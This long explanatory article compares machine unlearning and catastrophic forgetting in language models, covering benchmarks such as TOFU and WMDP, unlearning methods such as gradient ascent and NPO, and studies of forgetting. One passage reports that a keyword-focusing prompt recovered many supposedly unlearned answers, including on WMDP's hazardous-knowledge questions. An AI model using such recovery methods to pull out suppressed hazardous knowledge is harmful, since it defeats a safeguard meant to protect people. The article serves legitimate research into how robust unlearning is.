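# Is apparent unlearning in language models just catastrophic forgetting? The evidence from relearning

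## What are unlearning and catastrophic forgetting, and why can they be confused?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a chosen part of its data. Interest in it began with privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have a company delete their data, which is easy when the data are in a database but much harder once a neural network has trained on them. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, sorts today's motives into two groups: revoking access to private or copyrighted material, and correcting a model that has learned toxic text, stale facts or dangerous knowledge.

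Catastrophic forgetting, an older subject than unlearning, is the unwanted loss of knowledge or skill, sometimes a great deal of it, that tends to happen when a network trains on something new. Unlearning and catastrophic forgetting look alike in a model's answers, because in both cases the model gets a question wrong that it used to get right. An unlearning method can therefore score well by causing a broad loss that happens to include the items chosen for removal.

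### How a language model comes to hold a fact

A language model uses the text it is given to assign probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its output depends on its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer feeds it text and computes a loss that is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The developer then uses gradient descent to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. No one puts individual facts in particular places, and the model holds the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru only in the sense that its weights make "Lima" probable after the right prompts.

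In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies that gave each person six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Their performance then plateaued at the best level possible without knowing anything about specific individuals, and the plateau lasted longer when there were more people. The models learned to link names to attributes only after this plateau.

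Such models recall facts about a person roughly as follows. An early attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, combines the tokens of a name into one internal vector. Feed-forward layers then work much like a lookup table, with that vector as the key and the person's attributes as the stored value. A late attention layer selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence. The model uses the same feed-forward weights to recall facts about everyone.

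Language models learn and forget facts even during pretraining, the first phase of training, which uses a huge body of text. *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites an experiment in which Chang and colleagues inserted fictional facts into the pretraining data. The model's knowledge of a fact built up through many small updates, then decayed unless the fact appeared again. *LMEnt* (2025) likewise reports that a model kept learning and forgetting facts as pretraining proceeded.

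Fine-tuning continues the same training procedure on a pretrained model, using a smaller and more specialised dataset. Most unlearning methods for language models are a kind of fine-tuning with an altered loss, so a run meant to remove one thing also has the side effects of further training. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, say that fine-tuning may suppress a behaviour but often causes catastrophic forgetting of unrelated abilities, whereas unlearning aims to remove selected information and leave general usefulness intact. Researchers have to test whether a particular run achieved that aim.

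### The usual benchmark routine

The forget set is the data the model should lose, and the retain set is the data it should keep. Researchers judge success against a retrained reference, a model trained from the same starting point on everything except the forget set. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the ideal as m(f_unlearn, D) ≈ m(f_retrain, D). This means the unlearned model should score about the same as the retrained one on any body of text D, under any measure m. Retraining a large model for every deletion request costs too much, so practical methods only try to approximate the result.

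The benchmark TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, makes the comparison affordable by using people who do not exist. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned pretrained models on all 4,000 pairs for five epochs, that is, five passes through the data. For Llama-2-7B this raised the ROUGE score, a measure of how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer, from 0.36 to 0.98. (The 0.36 cannot be knowledge of the authors. A wrong answer phrased like the right one earns partial credit.)

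Next, the unlearning run targets 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. The retrained reference takes little compute here, since it needs only a second fine-tune that leaves those authors out. Maini and colleagues then test the model with questions about the targeted authors, the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general world facts.

Two scores, forget quality and model utility, summarize the results. Forget quality is based on a "truth ratio", which compares the probability that the model gives to wrong answers with the probability that it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A statistical test compares the distribution of these ratios on the forget set between the unlearned model and the reference model. Forget quality is the p-value of that test, so a high value means that the test found no significant difference between the two models. Model utility is the harmonic mean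 of nine measurements on the other three question sets, so it drops close to zero if any one measurement does.

MUSE replaces the invented authors with real text (BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books) and scores six properties, including whether the model still reproduces passages word for word and whether an outsider can detect that it was trained on the text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Pretrained models can already answer some of these questions, so the aim is to lower accuracy on them while keeping scores on general benchmarks unchanged.

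### Why shared weights cause forgetting

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave the classic demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They trained a small network on the seventeen single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the seventeen that involve a two. After a single pass through the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones correctly. Its answers got worse even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

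Language models show the same effect. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a model on twenty invented facts, one after another, without training it to forget any of them. The model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when each fact was taught as a repeated statement, and 46% when each was taught through varied examples.

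The reason is visible in a single layer. Suppose the layer multiplies a key vector k, which stands for the subject of a fact, by a weight matrix W to give a hidden state h = Wk, from which later layers read the answer. Training on a new fact produces an error signal δ, and a gradient step of size η changes W by −η δ k_newᵀ. The hidden state of an old fact, which the step was not about, therefore moves by

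−η (k_new · k_old) δ.

The term in brackets measures how similar the two keys are. It is zero only if they are perpendicular, which the keys of real facts seldom are. Two novelists' names, for example, occur in similar sentences and share many features. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) base their account of forgetting on this relation in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. A full model stacks many such layers with other operations between them, but a step that changes one fact still shifts the facts that resemble it.

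Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, takes the same kind of step with the sign reversed, to make the forget-set answers less probable. The term in brackets is unchanged, so the neighbours of the forgotten fact still move, but in the opposite direction.

The formula suggests that general forgetting is uneven. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares possible causes. Losses should spread widely if new facts displace old ones because the model is short of storage, but cluster among similar entities if overlapping internal representations interfere with each other. The paper favors the second explanation. So a loss that clusters around the forget set does not by itself show that an unlearning method worked selectively.

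The terminology adds to the confusion. Papers on unlearning often use "catastrophic forgetting" to mean the unintended damage unlearning causes. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses the term for models that lose unrelated knowledge or output only dots when unlearning is applied too strongly. The term properly covers any loss of earlier knowledge caused by training on something else, which can include knowledge in the forget set as well as the knowledge around it.

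### Three explanations for one wrong answer

Ansgar Pell is an invented novelist, born in Porto according to the fine-tuning data. The twenty questions about him are the forget set. The retain set includes questions about Ruta Holm, another invented novelist, who was born in Tartu. Before unlearning, the model correctly gives both birthplaces and the capital of Peru. Afterwards, it gives Pell's birthplace as Lisbon.

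One explanation is selective removal, in which the run removed the link between Pell and Porto from the weights but left almost everything else intact. Another is general forgetting, in which the run damaged a whole area of the model's knowledge, including what it knew about Pell. The third is suppression, in which the weights still hold the link but the model no longer outputs it.

| | Pell's birthplace | Holm's birthplace | Capital of Peru |
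|---|---|---|---|
| Selective removal | Wrong, and still wrong once the model's other knowledge is back | Right | Right |
| General forgetting | Wrong, and no harder to restore than other lost facts | Often wrong | Wrong if the damage is wide, right if it is local |
| Suppression | Wrong, though the weights still hold the answer | Right | Right |

A test of Pell's birthplace straight after the run gives the same result in every row. Testing Holm and Peru as well can expose general forgetting, but selective removal and suppression still look identical. Palit and colleagues note that, for any kind of forgetting, accuracy at one moment in training does not show whether knowledge is erased or hidden. Checking probabilities helps a little, because a model can start to answer wrongly while giving the true answer the same probability as before, which Maini and colleagues call an illusion of forgetting.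 To learn more, researchers have to intervene, usually by retraining the model briefly, and see what returns. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) classifies outcomes by whether the loss is confined to the forget set and whether relearning reverses it, and counts only a confined and irreversible loss as genuine erasure.

Holm is also a weaker check than it appears in the table. Many methods protect retain-set examples by training on them during the unlearning run. If Holm's questions are among those examples, the model rehearses the Tartu answer but gets no such practice on Pell, and Holm's score can stay high even if the model is forgetting facts it doesn't rehearse. TOFU rehearses only some of the retain set. The run draws one retain example for each forget example, so with ten authors to forget it makes about 1,000 draws over five epochs from 3,800 retained pairs. The retain score therefore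 mixes rehearsed and unrehearsed facts. A cleaner check would use invented authors who appear in the original fine-tuning but not in the unlearning run.

A model can get a good forgetting score because it is damaged in general. When Maini and colleagues unlearned more than the smallest forget set, the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable, and some produced gibberish. A model in that state has lost Pell's birthplace, but it would be odd to credit the method with removing that fact specifically.

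Some researchers have deliberately used catastrophic forgetting to unlearn data. Liu describes a 2023 unlearning competition on face images in which one approach was just to keep training on the retain set and hope that the model would catastrophically forget the rest. Many of the winning entries included fine-tuning on the retain set. This is acceptable under the behavioural definition of unlearning, which requires only that the model match the retrained reference. But we can learn little from that match about how the knowledge was lost or how easily it might return.

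When a model learned the target knowledge through fine-tuning, as in TOFU, there is a particular reason to suspect that part of the measured unlearning is catastrophic forgetting. The model learns a TOFU fact from five passes over a single phrasing, whereas it learns a well-known fact during pretraining from many wordings over a long period. The TOFU fact may be so fragile that almost any further training would make the model forget it.

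This complicates one of TOFU's findings. Maini and colleagues unlearned ten invented authors from Llama-2-7B with gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. Scores on the retained invented authors fell sharply along with the forget scores. Scores on real authors fell less, and scores on world facts hardly fell at all. The paper attributes this ordering to entanglement between neighbouring pieces of knowledge, which is reasonable, and the gap between real authors and world facts supports it. But the model had also only just learned the invented authors, and not the other two groups, so TOFU's question sets do not separate closeness to the forget set from recency of learning.

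WMDP avoids that problem because the hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining. Researchers still use it this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, applies unlearning directly to pretrained models, with specialist papers as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. But they have no retrained reference model, because building one would mean repeating all of pretraining without the hazardous text.

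## What do the standard unlearning methods do to the rest of the model?

Most unlearning runs on language models use gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation (NPO) to remove the forget set, and add a descent term or a KL term to preserve everything else. The methods differ in whether the pressure to forget eventually fades during training, and in how much of the model the added terms protect.

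Let π(y|x) be the probability the current model gives to answer y after question x, and let π₀(y|x) be the probability the model gave it before unlearning. A model produces an answer token by token, so log π(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. F is the forget set, R is the retain set, and E_F is the average over F.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, −log π(y|x). Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

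L_GA = E_F[log π(y|x)].

For one update, the developer takes a batch of forget-set questions and answers and computes the gradient ∇log π(y|x), the direction in which a change of weights would raise the answer's log-probability fastest. The weights θ then move a small step, of size η, the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇log π(y|x).

After the step, the model is a little less likely to answer "Porto" when asked where Ansgar Pell was born. Repeating such steps is meant to reverse the training that put the fact in the model. The reversal cannot be exact, because the original training steps started from different weights and were mixed with steps on thousands of other examples.

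Part of the damage comes from shared weights, since a training step that makes Pell's answer less likely also changes the answers about people with similar keys. Some also comes from penalizing every token. In "Ansgar Pell was born in Porto", only "Porto" needs to be forgotten, but the loss also makes "was", "born" and "in" less likely, and Ruta Holm's answer needs those words too. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* attributes the collapse of general ability to this indiscriminate penalty.

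Gradient ascent also has no stopping point. It lowers log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, and log p has no lower limit. The push gets stronger as the model forgets. The model computes p from a raw score for the token, and the gradient of log p with respect to that score is 1 − p. In ordinary training, the push therefore vanishes as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the push, whose size is 0.02 when the model is 98% sure of "Porto", 0.5 when it is half sure, and 0.999 when p has dropped to one in a thousand. The push stays close to 1 however small p becomes, so the run continues at full strength after the fact has gone.

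Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, describe the same problem by writing the gradient of log p as (1/p)∇p. They attribute excessive unlearning mainly to the factor 1/p, which grows as the token becomes less likely. But ∇p shrinks at almost the same rate, so the product levels off. This agrees with Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), who showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that each step can move a simple classifier's output by a roughly constant amount. For logistic regression, they proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps if the forget examples have little in common with one another.

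A reference model retrained without any text about Pell would still give "Porto" some probability, because it is a real city where a novelist might be born. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability past that level.

Wang and colleagues tracked a gradient ascent run of about 60 steps on Llama-2-7B to see when the harm occurs, using 5% of TOFU's invented authors as the forget set. At each step they compared the gradient of the unlearning loss with the gradient of the prediction loss on other data. This shows approximately whether the step makes the model worse at predicting that data. The harm to other data rose and fell with the effect on the forget set and was about as large. It occurred mostly between steps 20 and 40 and was greatest in the early layers.

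### Gradient difference and the KL term

The simplest protection is to keep training on the retain set during the run. Gradient difference does this with the loss

L = −a · CE(F) + c · CE(R),

where CE is the average prediction loss on a set, and a and c are weights that the developer chooses. One update draws examples from both sets and adds the two pushes together, making "Porto" less likely for Pell and "Tartu" more likely for Holm.

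Papers use the abbreviation "GD" differently. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the whole loss with both terms. *Understanding the Dilemma* uses it for gradient descent on the retain set alone, so its combination of "GA" and "GD" is what others call gradient difference. In *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026), the method labelled "GD+KL" is gradient ascent plus a KL term, with no descent term.

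The KL term takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. On retained data it equals

E_R[ Σ_v π(v|s) log( π(v|s) / π₀(v|s) ) ],

where s is the text so far and v runs over every possible next token. (Some authors swap the two distributions.) The term is zero when the current model and the original agree completely, and grows as they drift apart. A developer can add it to gradient ascent, to gradient difference or to NPO. The descent term looks only at the token that actually comes next, and rewards the model for growing more certain of it. The KL term compares whole distributions, so it also preserves the original model's second and third guesses, and it pulls the model back to how certain it used to be.

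Both terms repair damage only after it starts. If the model is 98% sure of "Tartu", the descent term's gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of only 0.02, and it grows only once the model has begun to lose the answer. The KL term has no gradient on the first step, because the two distributions are still identical. Neither term bounds the ascent term, so the total loss can still fall without limit as long as loss rises faster on the forget set than on the retain set.

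Wang and colleagues found that the KL term protected retained data better than the descent term, and they recommend it as the default. But even with the KL term, gradient ascent reduced the model utility of Llama-2-7B from 0.63 to 0.54 when the model had to forget 1% of the fictional authors in TOFU, and to zero when it had to forget 5% or 10%.

A retain-set term also protects only the abilities that the retain data exercise. Farashah and colleagues translated TOFU into ten languages, trained an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model on all of them, and then unlearned two authors in one language at a time. They used gradient difference, the same loss with a KL term, and NPO. The probability of retained answers fell in the language used for unlearning and, by less, in the others. Perplexity on ordinary web text also rose. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model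 with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.) The average rise across the ten languages was 0.55 after unlearning in English and 1.44 after unlearning in Farsi. Unlearning in English did the most harm to Indonesian, so the worst-hit language was not always the one used for unlearning. A control run would be needed to tell whether a few epochs of plain fine-tuning would do similar damage.

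### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues proposed NPO in 2024 to stop the runaway. They adapted it from preference training, in which a developer shows a model a preferred and a dispreferred answer to the same question. NPO keeps only the dispreferred answer and puts the forget-set answer in that place. Let r = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original probability. The loss is

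L_NPO = (2/b) · E_F[ log(1 + r^b) ],

where b is a positive temperature setting (strictly an inverse temperature, and usually written β). As r falls towards zero, log(1 + r^b) falls towards zero too, so the loss has a floor.

The gradient shows what the floor does to the steps. By the chain rule, the gradient of log(1 + r^b) is b · r^b/(1 + r^b) times the gradient of log r. The original model's probability is fixed, so the gradient of log r is just ∇log π(y|x). Multiplying by 2/b cancels the b in front and gives

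∇L_NPO = E_F[ w · ∇log π(y|x) ], with w = 2r^b / (1 + r^b).

NPO multiplies the gradient used in gradient ascent by a weight w. At the start r = 1 and w = 1, so the first NPO step is the same as a gradient ascent step. The weight then shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

How soon the weight w shrinks depends on b. If b = 0.1 and the log-probability of the full answer has fallen by 20, then r^b = e^(−20 × 0.1) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135, and w ≈ 0.27/1.135 ≈ 0.24. NPO is therefore still pushing at about a quarter of its original strength when the answer is about two billionths as likely as it was, though each token in a twenty-token answer keeps on average 37% of its probability. After a fall of 50, the weight is about 0.013. With b = 1, a fall of 20 cuts the weight to about four billionths, which almost stops the push. As b approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

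For any single example, NPO pushes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent and disturbs the same neighbours, but it moves the weights less far in total. In the logistic regression setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that under NPO the weights' distance from their starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Taking ten times as many steps therefore adds a roughly fixed amount to that distance, whereas under gradient ascent it multiplies the distance by ten.

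Wang and colleagues found that NPO also tends to give larger weights to examples whose removal does little harm to other data. This limits the damage to the rest of the model, but many of those examples also contribute little to the forgetting, so the unlearning is weaker.

Utility scores can make NPO look gentler than it is. When Wang and colleagues unlearned 5% of TOFU's invented authors from Llama-2-7B, NPO with a KL term lowered model utility from 0.63 to 0.53, while gradient ascent with the same term lowered it to zero. But NPO also lowered a separate measure of how strongly the model had stored the retained data, from 0.83 to 0.17. Model utility partly reflects knowledge of real authors and world facts, which the model had from pretraining, so it can stay fairly high even when the model loses most of what it had memorised about the other invented authors.

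### Collapse, in 2024 and since

The results that made NPO well known come from experiments on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. Zhang and colleagues ran each method for ten epochs and tracked TOFU's two scores, model utility and forget quality. Under gradient ascent, model utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then dropped too, because a model that writes gibberish no longer resembles the retrained reference. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. It is more drastic than catastrophic forgetting usually is, because the model loses the ability to write a sentence as well as the facts.

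When the forget set contained 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step and then declined steeply, with or without a retain term. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in where this peak fell, which makes it hard to stop training there. NPO's forget quality reached a plateau instead. When the forget set contained 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that kept forget quality above the 0.05 threshold while preserving most of the model's utility. With more weight on the retain term, it passed the threshold even when the forget set contained 90% of the authors.

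These results slightly overstate how well every method performs, because the paper compares the methods at the epoch where each had its best forget quality. Wang and colleagues, who trained for five epochs and used a KL term, got a forget quality below 0.0001 for NPO on both 5% and 10% of the authors. As Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2, both forget quality and utility improved. They suggest that the term preserves sentence patterns, so the model gives wrong answers in the fluent form a retrained model would use. TOFU's forgetting score therefore depends partly on how little general damage a run does.

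ShadowBench shows that the difference between the methods persists in newer models. Maharjan and Liu made Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn Elon Musk, using 300 question-answer pairs about him, and recorded perplexity on a general utility set after each epoch. The original model scored 4.7. At a learning rate of 0.00001 the three methods went as follows:

| Method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
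| Gradient ascent | 14.9 | 19 billion | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 12.8 | 12,200 | 535,000 |
| NPO with KL term | 9.7 | 77 | 82 |

A model that guessed uniformly over Llama 3's vocabulary would score about 128,000. Gradient ascent went far beyond ignorance, and made the model confident in wrong tokens. The KL term slowed the collapse without preventing it. NPO levelled off, as its gradient weight predicts, but at a perplexity some seventeen times that of the original model. It can fail as well. On another model, Qwen3-8B, a learning rate five times as high sent NPO's perplexity to 2,783 by the second epoch. (Newer losses such as JensUn also replace the unbounded ascent term with a bounded one.)

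Developers avoid settings like these, and Maharjan and Liu then tested only checkpoints that had not collapsed. Each test question describes a person without naming them and asks which of several other facts is true of that person. They kept only questions that the original model had answered correctly, so every score starts at 100%.

| Model and method | Questions about Musk | Questions about others | Utility perplexity |
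|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 58% | 77% | 13.1 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 69% | 74% | 11.6 |
| NPO with KL term | 65% | 76% | 34.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 100% | 100% | 4.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39% | 48% | 57.5 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 40% | 52% | 27.2 |
| NPO with KL term | 35% | 37% | 82.3 |

The third column covers Musk's "neighbours", similar people such as Mark Zuckerberg whom the run was not supposed to affect. With NPO on Llama, accuracy is nearly equal for Musk and his neighbours, and neither figure is far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On these questions, that run removed hardly more knowledge of Musk than of his neighbours, as one would expect from general forgetting. Qwen lost the answers to about a quarter of the questions about the neighbours, although its knowledge of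 Musk was still largely present. Its written reasoning named him in about nine out of ten questions.

The KL term did not reliably protect these neighbours, even though the retain set included questions about similar people. On Qwen, gradient ascent scored slightly lower on them with the term than without it. The two checkpoints came from different epochs, so this comparison is only approximate, but the term had no clear advantage with equal training either. After three epochs at the same learning rate, perplexity on the retained questions was 121 with the term and 26 without it.

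The checkpoints Maharjan and Liu chose show more damage than a cautious developer would see. For each method, they considered the runs that stopped naming Musk in direct answers and kept utility perplexity to roughly 100 or less, then picked the one with the highest perplexity on the forget set. Each method was therefore measured close to the point where it breaks the model. Milder runs did less harm but also forgot less. After one epoch of gradient ascent, Qwen's utility perplexity was only 5.7, but its perplexity on the forget set had barely risen, from 2.5 to 2.8.

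### Where the damage falls

An average score can also hide damage that is severe but local. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with retrained ones on individual examples. In one test, they deleted half of the "couch" pictures from a training set with 100 categories. After gradient ascent, accuracy on all test pictures was 69.6%, close to the retrained model's 72.1%, but accuracy on the couch pictures that were supposed to stay in the training data was 66.6%, against 99.7% for the retrained model.

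They also proved a version of this pattern for linear regression. If x_f is the feature vector of the deleted example and x_q that of a retained one, gradient ascent on the deleted example raises the expected squared error on the retained one by approximately

c · (x_q · x_f)² · σ²,

where σ² is the amount of noise in the data and c depends on the deleted example, the step size and the number of steps. The term in brackets is the same kind of similarity that determines how far one fact's update moves another fact in a language model's layer. Doubling the similarity quadruples the excess error.

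Training on the retain set only partly prevents this. Dolgova and Stich analysed a method that gives the deleted examples random labels while continuing to train on all the retained ones. In a simplified model, predictions on the retained training examples return to those of the retrained reference, but predictions on new examples that resemble the deleted ones may not. By this reasoning, rehearsing Holm's answers could restore them and still leave answers about a similar, unrehearsed novelist wrong. The effect does not always show up in accuracy. In the couch experiment, the random-label method scored 50.2% on unseen couches, almost the same as the retrained model's 49.6%. This evidence all comes from image classifiers and linear models. In language models, the drop in scores for TOFU's retained authors is consistent with it, though those authors were also the most recently learned.

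*Understanding the Dilemma* looks for damage in how a model uses its prompt. It removes each token in a question separately and measures how far the log-probability of the model's answer falls. The tokens with the largest effect are the key tokens for that answer. On questions about BBC news, averaged over six methods, the key tokens were much the same before and after unlearning for 70% of the answers that the model still got right and 35% of those that it now got wrong. On the Harry Potter books, the figures were 50% and 28%. In collapsed models, no token in the prompt influenced the output.

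This fits the idea that unlearning often cuts the link between a question's keywords and the answer, but it does not establish that the lost link caused the error. The study computes key tokens for whatever answer the model gives, and a different answer may naturally depend on different words. On the WMDP questions, the two figures were only 24% and 18%, so the measure hardly distinguishes remembered facts from forgotten ones.

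A follow-up test gives stronger evidence because it leaves the weights unchanged. The study added a short instruction to each question, telling the model to focus on particular keywords in it. This recovered 51% of the lost answers on the news questions and 31% on the books, so the weights must still have held information that favoured many of the right answers. However, the method tries many combinations of keywords, which gives a guess more chances to succeed, so the 54% recovered on WMDP's multiple-choice questions should be treated with particular caution.

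### The order of earlier training

Two models can learn from the same data and still react differently to the same unlearning run. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, proved this for linear regression with more parameters than data. They trained one model on dataset A and then B, and another on B and then A, which leaves a small difference Δ between their weights. Both models then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set. After t steps the difference has become

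(I + M)^t Δ,

where I is the identity matrix and M = (2η/k)XᵀX, with X holding the k forget examples. Each step stretches the part of Δ that lies along the forget examples, so the two models' predictions drift apart exponentially. (The growth is exponential here, and only linear in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, because with squared error the push keeps growing as the error grows.) There is only one retrained reference, and two models that are moving apart cannot both stay close to it. An algorithm that uses only the forget set, and knows nothing of the model's history, therefore cannot guarantee a match. The result does not cover gradient difference or the KL term, which use retained data.

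Language models behaved similarly within a single epoch of unlearning. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's fictitious authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They varied only the position of the refusal stage, then made every model unlearn the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO, or a variant of NPO that does not need the original model. In some models, the change in accuracy on mathematics problems after unlearning differed by more than 20% between orders. A difference that large would normally be taken as evidence for or against an unlearning method, but here the method was the same.

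The order also affected how quickly the models forgot. In nearly every combination of model and method, unlearning was slowest when it came straight after the refusal stage. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when the refusal stage had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. This is probably partly because a freshly trained answer has a probability close to 1, where gradient ascent is weakest. That can't fully explain it, because some models with nearly identical starting probabilities also forgot at different speeds. TOFU always starts unlearning straight after the fine-tuning that taught the facts, so it tests methods in the order that Yu and colleagues found slowest.

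## What does ordinary further training make a model forget, and is it really gone?

To judge an unlearning run, we need to know which items ordinary further training would have made the model forget anyway, and whether the model has lost those items or only stopped producing them.

### Some items go whatever the model learns next

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, measured ordinary forgetting document by document in OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data is public. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on each of 85 new tasks, such as question answering and summarisation, and then checked how much worse each copy had become at predicting about 140,000 documents from the original pretraining data. They recorded the results in a matrix, where the entry z_ij is the rise in log-perplexity (the average loss per token) on document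 j after the model learned task i.

A matrix that size could hold almost any pattern. Jin and Ren tried to reproduce it with a very simple one:

z_ij ≈ a_i · b_j.

Here a_i is a single number for how much forgetting task i causes, and b_j is a single number for how easily document j is forgotten. A matrix of this form has rank 1. If the formula fitted perfectly, a document with twice the b_j of another would be forgotten twice as much after every task. The task would affect how much the model forgets, but not which documents it forgets most. Adding a second or third product of the same kind raises the rank and allows particular tasks to cause more forgetting of particular documents. On OLMo-7B, for example, pages from the programming site Stack Overflow were forgotten less after summarisation tasks and more after certain paraphrasing tasks.

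On the OLMo models, the rank-1 formula explained more than half of the variation in forgetting (R² above 0.5), and the rank-3 formula explained about 69%. The rank-1 formula would also fit well if tasks differed greatly in how much forgetting they caused but all documents were equally easy to forget, so its fit is not conclusive on its own.

A prediction test by Jin and Ren gives better evidence that much of the forgetting falls on the same items whatever the model learns next. They tried to predict which of an instruction-tuned OLMo model's correct answers would turn wrong after it learned a new task, using results from other tasks and a check of 30 old examples. One predictor adds a number for the task to a number for the example, so it ranks the examples in the same order for every task. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted losses that really happen with the share of real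 losses it catches, was 55.8 out of 100, against 6.4 for random guessing. A predictor that could adjust the order to the task scored only slightly higher, at 58.2. All the predictors did worse on unfamiliar kinds of task, scoring about 43 or 44.

The pattern is weaker in newer models. On a common set of 19 tasks, a rank-3 matrix explained more than 88% of the variation for the older open models Pythia and MPT, about 75% for OLMo-7B and about 65% for OLMo 2. If that trend has continued, the new task matters more in current models than in these.

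Jin and Ren also found that resemblance to the new task hardly predicted forgetting. On OLMo-1B, they compared tasks and documents by their words, their internal representations and their gradients, and no measure had a correlation with actual forgetting above 0.1 in either direction. This seems to conflict with the idea that a training step mostly disturbs facts with similar keys. Both can be true, because that idea concerns single facts, whereas Jin and Ren averaged over whole tasks and over documents of up to 2,048 tokens, most of which state no particular fact. Still, researchers can't work out what ordinary training would have removed by looking for similar topics, so they have to run the training and check.

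### Knowledge that arrives late is fragile

One reason some items are fragile is that the model learned them late. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, using only ordinary training. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on web text, trained them on text about music until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. The models differed only in how much of the music text the researchers had already mixed into pretraining, from none to all of it.

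Before the chemistry stage, all the models predicted music text about equally well. Afterwards, those trained on more of it during pretraining had forgotten less. In a second experiment, every model was trained on each piece of music text exactly once, either in pretraining or later. Early exposure still improved retention, so repetition alone did not explain the benefit. A one-billion-parameter model also benefited from early exposure.

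Feng and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network. If the specialised material appears during pretraining, the network develops features that respond only to that material. Later training on another subject never activates those features, so they get no gradient and don't change. Without early exposure, the network can only learn the material by adjusting features it also uses for other things, and the next round of training overwrites the adjustment. Real language models are not linear, and the experiments measured prediction loss rather than recall of facts. But the experiments do show that two models can perform equally well on some material and differ greatly in how long they keep it.

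*Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned models on a small collection of facts, then trained them on other material. The models forgot the most when the new material was another collection of facts. Accuracy on randomly generated key-value strings fell to 13%. Training on code, mathematics or chat caused less forgetting. How much a model forgets in a control run therefore depends heavily on the training material the researchers choose.

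Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts from pretraining. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their biography models on new people, recall of the people from pretraining collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Continuing to train on part of the original data caused no such loss, so the new facts were responsible rather than further training itself.

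Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared how pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge is forgotten in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They matched real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. The models knew the real items from pretraining and learned the invented ones by fine-tuning. They then ran the unlearning method NPO with identical settings on each group and measured accuracy after every epoch, relative to its starting value. On both models, accuracy on fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first epoch, while accuracy on pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. Averaged over eight unlearning methods, the gap was smaller, partly because some methods caused hardly any forgetting and others severely damaged the model.

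These curves show that the same unlearning run looks far more effective on knowledge the model has just acquired. They come from unlearning rather than ordinary training, so they do not show how much a control run would have removed.

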